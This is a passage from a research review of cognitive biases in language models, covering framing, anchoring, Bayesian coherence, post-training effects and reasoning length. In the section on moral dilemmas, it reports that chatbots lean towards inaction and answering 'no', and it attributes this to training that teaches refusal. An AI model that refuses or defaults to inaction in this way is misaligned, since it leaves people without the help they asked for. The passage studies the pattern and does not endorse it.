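Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans put 25 investment questions to 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and compared their answers to biased and neutral wordings. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) reports that the models reliably showed framing, anchoring, loss aversion and sunk-cost effects. But the study covers 11 biases (LeCompte, *AIs Only Human?*, 2026), so it has only two or three questions for each.

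### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested fewer models but chose them to compare sizes and generations. They used three models from each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama): a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. All 12 date from 2022 to 2024. Each model answered 16 classic questions 100 times.

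Ten of the questions are about beliefs, and logic or probability theory determines the right answer. Seven of these cover base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring, two kinds of overconfidence, a logic puzzle with cards, and the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads). The other three test whether the model's answers reflect the fact that small samples vary more than large ones.

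The other six are about preferences, judged against expected utility. Five cover loss aversion, present bias, the weighting of probabilities, a dislike of unknown odds, and narrow framing, which means considering a decision in isolation from the rest of one's money. The sixth is Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices that lead to the same final totals, one described as gains and the other as losses. Bini and colleagues counted taking the certain amount with gains and gambling with losses as human-like, and taking the certain amount both times as rational.

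The table gives the average share of each kind of answer for the four large advanced models. Some answers were neither rational nor human-like.

| Model | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 15% | 52% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 7% | 6% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51% | 48% | 39% | 49% |

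The differences between families hold when all 12 models are included. Compared with GPT models, Gemini models were 23 percentage points less likely to answer preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer belief questions rationally.

The large advanced models answered belief questions more rationally than the older and smaller models did, but answered preference questions less rationally. On belief questions, their rate of rational answers was 41 percentage points higher than the older models' and 24 points higher than the smaller models'. On preference questions, it was 23 points lower than the older models' and 33 points lower than the smaller models'. If human-like preferences came from a shortage of computing capacity, they should have faded as the models grew. The size comparison is rough because most of the companies don't publish their models'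 sizes, and the "smaller" GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

A forecasting task supports the result about beliefs, using data the models could not have memorised. The researchers generated series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a random shock, then showed the models a chart of 40 values and asked for the next ones. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. People tend to forecast as if the fraction were higher, so they might say 30. The smaller models made the same mistake. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the right fraction, but they too overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Giving these large models the formula behind the series made their short-term forecasts worse, although it makes no difference to people.

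The evidence about preferences is more mixed. Bini and colleagues also showed six of the models charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much they would invest. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart are gains. The paper counts the larger models as more human-like because they responded more positively to such charts than the smaller models did. But the smaller models mostly invested less in response to them. Adding up the paper's coefficients shows that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still invest slightly less, and only Claude 3 Opus invests more, as people do.

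The format of the 16 questions may also have encouraged human-like choices. The models had to fill in a template that put the choice before the explanation, so they couldn't work through a problem before choosing. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before choosing, its choices had a 0.90 correlation with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people. So on ordinary gambles, a model that reasons first can be much less human-like than the six preference questions suggest.

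In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng found that, within a single task, irrelevant positive images made a model's risky choices 16.8 percentage points more common but barely changed its stated probabilities, which stayed close to the Bayesian answers. The change in its choices therefore came from something other than its probability estimates.

### Judging causes

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 judgments about an effect with two independent causes. Suppose a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. If the car won't start and the driver finds the tank empty, a flat battery becomes less likely, because the empty tank already explains the problem. Psychologists call this explaining away. If the driver hasn't yet tried to start the car, finding the tank empty doesn't change the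 probability that the battery is flat.

When an effect has occurred and either of two causes could explain it, learning that one cause is present should lower the estimate of the other. People tend to make this adjustment, called explaining away, too weakly. They also treat one cause as a sign of the other, even when told that the causes are independent. Most of the models showed neither bias. They explained away more strongly than the students, and when the effect was unknown, learning about one cause hardly changed their estimate of the other. A minority treated the causes as linked.

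To make memorised knowledge less useful, the researchers replaced terms such as "interest rates" with random strings of letters and digits. They also added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments barely changed, but those of many other models changed more. With the irrelevant text, models treated the causes as linked more often, though still less than the students had. The students saw only the original versions, so nobody knows how much the changes would have affected them.

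The students' weak explaining away may not be an error. When they learned that the second cause was present, their estimate for the first was only about 10 percentage points lower than when the second was absent. But the problems left out how strong the causes were and how often the effect happened without them. Suppose someone thinks that each cause is present half the time, and that the effect occurs 40 percent of the time with neither cause, 70 percent with one and 85 percent with both. If the effect occurs, they should put the first cause at 64 percent when the second is absent and 55 percent when it is present, a difference of 9 points. Someone who thinks that either cause always produces the effect, and that nothing else does, should say 100 and 50 percent.

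Dettki and colleagues found that the students allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models, which treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. Outside the laboratory, the students' assumption is often better, since a car may also fail to start for an unmentioned reason, such as a broken starter motor. Treating independent causes as linked is harder to justify, and it is the clearest example of a human bias that most models avoided.

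### Framing in investment ratings

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, tested nine OpenAI models in *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026). Each model received 900 prompts covering ten scenarios, with the same figures described either positively or negatively. In one scenario, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), a firm had either kept 77 percent of its clients or lost 23 percent. The wording changed the models' evaluations most for client retention and for drawdowns, which are falls in an investment's value from its peak.

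Explaining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Including both the positive and the negative description worked best, which is unsurprising because it removes most of the difference between the two prompts.

These models can easily subtract 77 from 100, so trouble matching the two descriptions probably isn't the cause. The wording may instead have conveyed information. An analyst who writes about lost clients may be worried about them, and a model trained on human text could have learned to notice this. As with the labels on ground beef, researchers could test this by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording.

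### Measurement problems

All 16 of Bini and colleagues' questions come from published research, much of it decades old. A model's training text may contain the questions, the common wrong answers and explanations of the right ones. All four large advanced models answered the Linda question and the gambler's fallacy question correctly every time, but those answers may have come from the training text rather than from reasoning.

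Knowledge of the research can also make a model more biased. Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions about the theory, the models gave rational answers 29 percentage points less often and human-like answers 20 points more often than when they were simply told to act as a rational investor. That simpler instruction had increased rational answers by only about 4 points. The summary may have prompted the models to reproduce the behaviour it described, or it may have distracted them.

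A small set of questions can mislead even when a model answers each one many times. Of the three questions about sample size, GPT-4 got the first two right every time and the third wrong every time. Llama 3 70B always got the second wrong and usually or always got the other two right. A researcher who used only the second question would have concluded that Llama had the bias and GPT-4 didn't. Using only the third would have led to the opposite conclusion. Asking a question 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but reveals little about how the model would answer similar questions.

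Models can also favour an option because of its position. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that language models are highly sensitive to the order in which they receive information. In Bini and colleagues' published prompt for the question about gains and losses, the certain amount is option B both times. A model that always answered "B" would therefore count as perfectly rational, as Llama 3 70B did on this question. A model that always gambled would be just as consistent but would count as neither rational nor human-like.

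Many studies also report the size of an effect without its direction. Suppose one model rates a firm 7 out of 10 when told it "kept 77 percent" of its clients and 5 when told it "lost 23 percent", while another gives the opposite ratings. A signed bias score is +2 for the first model and −2 for the second, but an unsigned score is 2 for both, so readers can't tell from it that only the first model's bias resembles people's. Noise can also look like bias in an unsigned score. If wording has no effect on a model but its ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, two ratings will still differ by 1.1 points on average.

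Finally, researchers sometimes use one name for different biases, so a model can pass one test of confirmation bias and fail another. Bini and colleagues tested it with a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, and three of the four large advanced models solved it every time. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, use the same term for models that keep their first judgment of an investment as contrary evidence builds up, which they found happened often.

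### Could the apparent biases be reasonable?

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the evidence for many alleged biases in these models is weaker than it looks. Some philosophers and psychologists have long defended human judgments in the same way, by arguing that the experimenter used the wrong norm or that the subject used the available information well.

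One of Thorstad's cases is anchoring in computer code. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt gave two early code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, programming problems with task descriptions and examples of correct results. Before each problem, they inserted a similar function that ended with wrong lines, such as ones that printed a value instead of returning it. In most versions, the function began with lines from the correct solution. The models solved fewer problems when the function was inserted, and their answers often included some of the wrong lines.

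Thorstad replies that an anchor's influence is a bias only if the anchor is irrelevant or gets too much weight. This code was relevant, and because models are trained mostly on helpful prompts, it is reasonable for them to treat the code they receive as helpful.

The models shouldn't be judged only on misleading code, because following the code they are given can help them overall. Suppose a model solves 50 percent of its problems without extra code, 70 percent when it follows correct code and 20 percent when it follows wrong code. If 90 percent of the code it is given is correct, following the code raises its success rate from 50 to 65 percent. Still, the models also had examples of correct results. A model that checked the code against these examples could have detected wrong lines and avoided many of the errors while keeping most of the benefit.

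The defence is weaker when the anchor carries no information. Bini and colleagues based their anchoring question on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer every time and Claude 3 Opus 57 percent of the time, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. These last two didn't follow the anchor even though they also learned mostly from helpful text, which might lead a model to assume that any number in a prompt is there for a reason. A more direct test would describe the same number as random in some prompts and as an expert's estimate in others. A reasonable model should move towards the number only when it is described as an expert's estimate.

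Thorstad also disputes Lin and Ng's claim that a model showed availability bias. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, and 85 percent of the descriptions in the dataset were labeled "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and assumed that an unbiased model would choose each category 20 percent of the time. Thorstad rightly objects that a sensible learner would use what it had learned about how common each category was.

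But the model doesn't seem to have steadily learned a base rate. Lin and Ng's scores imply that it chose "no interaction" 46 percent of the time after 10 training examples, 98 percent after 100, 60 percent after 1,000 and 72 percent after all 25,296. Lin and Ng used the wrong norm, but that doesn't make the model's behaviour reasonable.

Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, defends some apparent biases but accepts that language models show a real and undesirable framing effect in the disease problem.

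### Results compared with the predictions

The table compares these results with the earlier predictions, which were for agents that had not learned from human text. The percentages are the shares of human-like answers in Bini and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Most of the named models are from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's best.

The results only loosely follow the division between general and human-specific biases. Agents that judge detailed statements from fewer samples should generally make conjunction errors, yet none of the four models did. Present bias was common even though the questions stated the rewards exactly, so poor forecasting is an unlikely cause.

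| Bias | Prediction | Result in language models | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | General | Mixed: Llama 100%, Claude 57%, GPT-4 and Gemini 0% | Bini and colleagues' four |
| Availability | General | Disputed: the model favoured a category that was common in training | GPT-3 |
| Framing | General | Common: GPT-4, Claude and Gemini 100%, Llama 0% on gains and losses; wording also changed investment ratings | Bini and colleagues' four; nine OpenAI models (CFA Institute) |
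| Base-rate neglect | General in agents that are too small for their tasks | Rare: Claude 10%, others 0%, though Claude's other answers were also wrong | Bini and colleagues' four |
| Conjunction errors | General | Absent: all 0%, though GPT-3 made the error | Bini and colleagues' four; GPT-3 |
| Confirmation bias | Contested | Mixed: Llama 76% and others 0% on the card puzzle; models often held on to first judgments of investments | Bini and colleagues' four; several models (Lee and colleagues) |
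| Sunk costs | Contested | Present in investment questions | 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (Auburn University) |
| Loss aversion | Contested | Mixed: Gemini 88%, Claude 66%, GPT-4 and Llama 0% | Bini and colleagues' four |
| Present bias | Contested | Common: Claude and Gemini 100%, Llama 93%, GPT-4 0% | Bini and colleagues' four |
| Self-serving bias | Human-specific | Mostly absent: Llama overestimated its own performance 100% of the time, others 0% | Bini and colleagues' four |

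## Do language models get these biases from their limits or from human text?

A language model may be anchored because its computation is limited or because it imitates people who were anchored, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. But extra capacity should affect the bias differently depending on the cause. If a network learned only to predict human text, it would imitate people more accurately, so its bias would stay at the human level. The bias would shrink in a network that learned only from correct answers but was too small to work them out fully.

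Researchers can vary the training text and the network separately. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), which looks for bias in opioid prescribing, describes training three kinds of network on each of three datasets of 89 billion tokens, which gave nine models. If models trained on the same text share a bias even though their networks differ, the bias probably comes from the text.

Training large models from scratch is expensive, so most of the evidence on cognitive biases comes from weaker comparisons. Researchers compare models before and after post-training, or check whether a model's errors have the exact numerical pattern that a limit would produce.

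### Before and after post-training

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. One test was for the certainty effect. A model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000, then between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second pair only multiplies both probabilities by four, so expected utility theory requires the same choice both times, but people tend to switch to the certain $3,000. The bias score is the increase, from the first pair to the second, in the share of answers that pick the $3,000 option.

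The original GPT-3 scored 0.00. A version fine-tuned on instructions scored 0.24, and one that also learned from human ratings scored 0.67. With fine-tuning, Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 and T5's from 0.09 to 0.17. Fine-tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion was. Results for the decoy effect were mixed.

These scores seem to show that post-training causes the biases, but a pretrained model may score zero because it doesn't understand the question. A model that picks the $3,000 option half the time in both pairs shows no certainty effect, but it also shows no understanding of the gambles. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. They compared the probabilities that pretrained models assigned to each possible answer, but let the fine-tuned models write their answers out.

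In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) therefore swapped the fine-tuning data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published both the pretrained models and the fine-tuning data. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained only a limited set of parameters added to each model. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, which produced 12 models. Each time they used a different random seed, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the added parameters.

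Each model was then tested for 32 biases, each scored from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
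| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Preference for the status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Framing, hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and anchoring depended mostly on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depended on the fine-tuning data.

The researchers compared whole patterns by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measuring how well the points clustered. The measure is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for no grouping. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 at random. The ordering was the same in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

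Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The direction is clear, but a score of 0.104 is close to no grouping. The paper's average scores imply that changing the pretrained model mattered more than changing the fine-tuning data for 18 of the 32 biases, and less for 13. Chance also had a large effect. With OLMo and Tulu-2, the three seeds gave scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo preference, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

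Even a much stronger result would not show that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining text, but also in size, architecture and pretraining task. Any of these differences could explain why OLMo is more sensitive to framing. The experiment separates early from late training, but imitation of human text and a lack of capacity could both have their effect early.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) separates the biases of a newer model, OLMo 3, by whether they persisted when the question was reworded. Those that persisted more often matched the answer the model already preferred after pretraining, while those that disappeared more often came from fine-tuning.

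### Changing the text

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to the ideal experiment in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, though they studied social stereotypes instead of errors of judgment. They examined 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in many pairs, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. A model with no preference for stereotypes would assign the stereotype a higher probability in 50 percent of pairs.

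On one set of pairs, a model trained on the Dolma text collection scored 61.0 percent, one trained on a different collection scored 61.9 percent, and one trained on a mixture of the two scored 63.5 percent. These differences are small. When a smaller model was trained ten times on the same text, its scores varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Human text is almost certainly the source of the stereotypes, because a shortage of memory or time could not make a network associate Italians with laziness. All 25 datasets consist largely of human writing, so swapping one for another doesn't remove the stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues found more direct evidence by counting how often words appear together. The more strongly the training text linked a group with the stereotyped word, compared with the opposite word, the more a model tended to prefer the stereotyped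 sentence. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps.

The finding shows that a model can absorb a bias from text very early, and that a bias which persists across many datasets may still come from something they share. For anchoring, a proper test would need text without anchored estimates, which are much harder to find and remove than a pair of words.

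### When post-training adds something

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung et al., 2025) compared several models' responses to moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked about refraining from an action instead of taking it. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

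A model can exaggerate a human bias even if it learned the bias by imitating people. If 60 percent of people would choose inaction, a model that always gives the most probable answer will choose it 100 percent of the time. The preference for "no" is harder to explain by imitation, because people didn't have it. A plausible cause is that training chatbots to be cautious also teaches them to refuse.

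Post-training can also pass on biases from pretraining. Developers often train a chatbot on scores from a separate reward model, which is usually a pretrained language model further trained to predict which answers human raters will prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about communion, such as friendship. Training on more data about raters' preferences reduced the difference. A chatbot could therefore acquire a bias from its reward model's pretraining, even if that bias was absent from its own pretraining and from the raters' preferences.

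### Architecture and the pull of probable answers

A network's design might produce some biases regardless of its training text. Song and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2025) on one design feature, causal masking. In each layer of a language model, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from tokens in the text. The mask limits this average to the token itself and earlier tokens, because the model has to predict each word without seeing what follows.

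Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can see. After one layer, the third token holds one third of its information from each position. In the next layer, it averages three mixtures. The first consists entirely of token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. Token 1's share is now

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61 percent

compared with 28 percent for token 2 and 11 percent for token 3. After another layer, the first token's share is 79 percent. This network has learned nothing, yet it already favours whatever comes first.

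Real networks learn which tokens to attend to, keep a direct copy of each token's information, and mark each token's position, so training can cancel or reverse this tendency. The tendency could still contribute to anchoring, since the anchor usually comes before the question. Researchers could test this by moving the anchor to the end of the prompt. If the anchor's effect depends on its position, neither a shortage of computing time nor the meaning of the number can fully explain it.

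The training task creates another pull, towards answers that are common in text. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent of the time when it was an improbable one, although the decoding steps were equally easy. Bayes' rule suggests why:

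P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the coded letters in "the cat sat on the ____" spell "mitt", and the model's rough decoding makes "mitt" four times as likely as "mat". If "mat" is 20 times as common as "mitt" in that sentence, the model will favour "mat" by 5 to 1 and get it wrong. If its decoding were accurate enough to favour "mitt" by 1,000 to 1, it would favour "mitt" by 50 to 1 overall. The error therefore depends on both the text, which makes "mat" more probable, and the model's limited ability to decode, which leaves too little evidence to outweigh that. It makes little sense to attribute a bias of this kind to only one of them.

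### Matching the numbers

A theory that predicts exact numbers should be harder to satisfy by accident. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 in this way. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. For example,

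P(rain) + P(cold without rain) − P(rain or cold) = 0

because any day with rain or cold is either rainy or cold without rain.

The Bayesian sampler, the model in which people count a few imagined cases and then pull the result towards 50 percent, predicts how far such sums will be from zero. With ten samples and a prior of strength 1, the average estimate is 5/6 of the true probability plus 1/12. In the sum above, the true probabilities cancel out, leaving

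1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 8.3 percentage points

A sum with two positive and two negative terms should average zero, and a sum with two more positive terms than negative ones should average 16.7 points. People's answers follow this pattern, and the language models' deviations also grew as positive terms outnumbered negative ones by more.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times. As with people, the answers varied most when their average was near 50 percent and least when it was near 0 or 100. The Bayesian sampler predicts this too, because if someone imagines ten days and counts the rainy ones, the count varies most between attempts when the chance of rain is 50 percent.

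But many other processes would leave the same traces. Suppose an agent pulls every estimate a fraction k of the way towards some value m, for any reason. Each sum will then be off by

k × m × (number of positive terms − number of negative terms)

which has the same proportions as the sampler's prediction. Even an agent that answered "50 percent" to everything would fit, with deviations of 50 and 100 points. Imitation fits as well. If a model gave the average human answer to every question, its sums would equal the average human sums exactly. Variation near 0 and 100 percent is small for almost any process, since there is little room to vary. The amount of variation in a model's answers also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks among the tokens the network considers probable. A user can change it without changing the network's calculation at all.

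Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-word training might produce a real version of the sampler. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to averaging over possible explanations of the text so far, each weighted by its prior probability and how well it fits that text. The prior would then pull the model's probability judgments much as it does in the sampler. One of the assumptions, that the order of the data doesn't matter, is not strictly true of words.

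The best evidence against pure imitation in their study is that, in both families, the larger model's sums were closer to zero, whereas a better mimic should have stayed at the human level. Similarly, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that across five model families, larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more nearly as Bayes' rule requires. The cause could be greater capacity, or larger models may learn more from the textbooks and worked examples in their training text, which would make them better mimics of people who know probability theory.

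### Tests on newer models

Four newer tests help to separate these explanations, though none does so completely. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short records and asked related questions in separate chats. In one item, a newspaper that may be careful or careless reports on whether a factory will close. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8 percent. The factory will close with a probability of 11.4 percent if it is careful and 37.4 percent if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

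0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7 percent

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than the implied figures, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Potash takes this difference in direction as a sign that the errors come from each model's training and not from a shared heuristic.

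That inference is premature, because one heuristic can produce gaps in both directions. In the factory example, the Bayesian sampler with ten samples would give an average direct answer of 33.9 percent, higher than the implied figure of 33.0. If the probability that the newspaper is careful were 74.2 percent instead, the direct answer would be 23.4 percent, lower than the implied figure of 24.3. A better test would check whether the direction of each model's gap changes from item to item as the sampler predicts.

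Part of the incoherence may come from asking each question in a separate chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on forecasting questions, with ten scenarios for each of three basic rules of probability. When each question had its own chat, nearly every model broke nearly every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in one.

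These models could evidently apply the rules when given their earlier answers. This is consistent with a memory limit and resembles the earlier example, in which an agent avoids the conjunction fallacy by using the same imagined Lindas for both statements. It also complicates the comparison with people, who can usually remember what they said a few questions ago.

Other results suggest that models have learned particular famous problems. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, broke the conjunction rule in at most 10 percent of cases. But in 27 to 47 percent of cases, they failed to move a probability steadily in one direction as the evidence for it grew stronger. If the models had overcome a general limit, both errors should have become rare. The conjunction fallacy is far better known, so training text contains many more warnings against it.

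*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on two versions of a question like the one about Linda. Jev always chose correctly in the original version and always chose wrongly in an edited version, whichever answer came first. It gave its wrong answers an average probability of about 95 percent. The logic was the same in both versions, so Jev's success on the original can't have come from a general grasp of the rule. Learning from human text may therefore lead a model to avoid a bias as well as to acquire one.

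### Biases inside the network

With open models, researchers can also examine the calculation that produces an answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogBias* with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 80 layers each. A model's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They gave the models pairs of prompts, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. They used the average difference in activity between the two to find a direction, v, for each of four groups of biases: judgment (including anchoring and sunk costs), the order of information, stereotypes, and a preference for the first option listed.

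Using a model's activity, a simple classifier identified which kind of prompt the model had received with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent. Accuracy had been even higher in an earlier version, but only because one prompt in each pair contained an extra instruction. The revised prompts have the same structure, but one calls past examples "reliable indicators" and the other says they "do not reliably predict" the future. The classifier may have detected this difference in advice, whether or not the model's answer was biased.

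Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce the biases by subtracting some of this direction from the model's activity, h, as it worked:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent. Llama's scores on 25 other tests barely changed, but the treatment for judgment biases lowered Qwen's by 19 percentage points.

The control experiments weaken the case that v represents a bias. Subtracting a random direction also reduced biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a general disturbance to the model, since a model that is less affected by its prompt will also be less affected by an anchor in it.

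Finding a direction for anchoring wouldn't reveal where it came from, since a network could learn the same direction from copying people or from having too little capacity. Comparing a model's activity before and after post-training is more informative. Yahia and colleagues did this for stereotypes. They added noise to the words that name a group, which disrupts the model's preference, then restored the original activity at one place in the network to see how much of the preference returned. They also transplanted activity between the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model, in both directions. In three model families, post-training left the places that mattered largely unchanged. Researchers could use the same transplant to test whether post-training creates the certainty effect or only brings out something learned in pretraining.

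## Does thinking longer remove the biases?

If reasoning tokens act like the steps in the early-stopping model, anchoring should weaken as a language model writes more before answering. In the earlier example, where each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, ten more steps remove 89 percent of it. Experimenters can test this by asking a model for more or less reasoning and counting the tokens.

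### A test with measured reasoning

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, ran this test on six biases, using five short management scenarios for each from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Every scenario has a control version and a version with a manipulation, such as an added anchor. Models answer both on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families answered each version ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls in all.

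Kraishan scored each scenario with a signed bias score:

s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the model's answers move in the same direction as people's. Suppose an anchor raises a model's average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 6.6. The score is +0.16 if the anchor also raises people's answers, and −0.16 if it lowers them.

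| Bias | Average signed score | Statistically secure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment (a sunk-cost effect) | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | −0.035 | No |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation had negative average scores in all seven models, the reverse of the human bias. But each bias had only five scenarios, and only the framing reversal was too consistent to attribute to chance. Loss aversion scores, for instance, varied widely between scenarios.

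Kraishan varied the amount of thinking by requesting ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, then counted how many the models used. Actual use had little relation to the ceilings, and most of the intended range of thinking didn't occur. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0, 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the four settings. GPT-5.1 used none at the lowest setting and about 117 at each of the others. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a ceiling of 0, and often exceeded the ceiling of 1,024.

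The reasoning model was not less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart in any of the four families. The reasoning models' unsigned scores, which measure bias regardless of direction, were 0.031 higher on average, a difference small enough to be chance. No model's unsigned score reliably fell as it used more tokens. In Claude and GPT-5.1, where Kraishan could switch thinking on and off in the same network, more thinking moved the signed scores slightly further from the human direction.

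These averages are a poor test of early stopping, because they mix anchoring with five biases that the anchoring model doesn't cover. Kraishan also found no reliable trend for anchoring alone, but that result is based on five scenarios. Among the seven, anchoring ranged from +0.11 in the thinking version of Qwen3 to +0.20 in Claude without thinking. The study could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning, but a benefit as large as the one in the worked example is harder to reconcile with the data.

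The unsigned score may also be large for an agent that makes no mistakes by the standard of expected value. Kraishan suggests that an agent choosing purely by average payoff would produce the reversal in the loss aversion scenarios. Loss aversion scores are the largest of the six, and they could rise as a model's choices improved if thinking makes it weigh payoffs more exactly, as it did for GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' gambles.

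One added instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, may have reduced anchoring slightly. When Kraishan added it, the anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the effect. If the instruction did nothing, a result at least this strong would still occur about 6 percent of the time.

The study can't show how very long reasoning affects the biases, since no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. Most of its models are also from 2025 and well behind today's best.

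### Where reasoning does help

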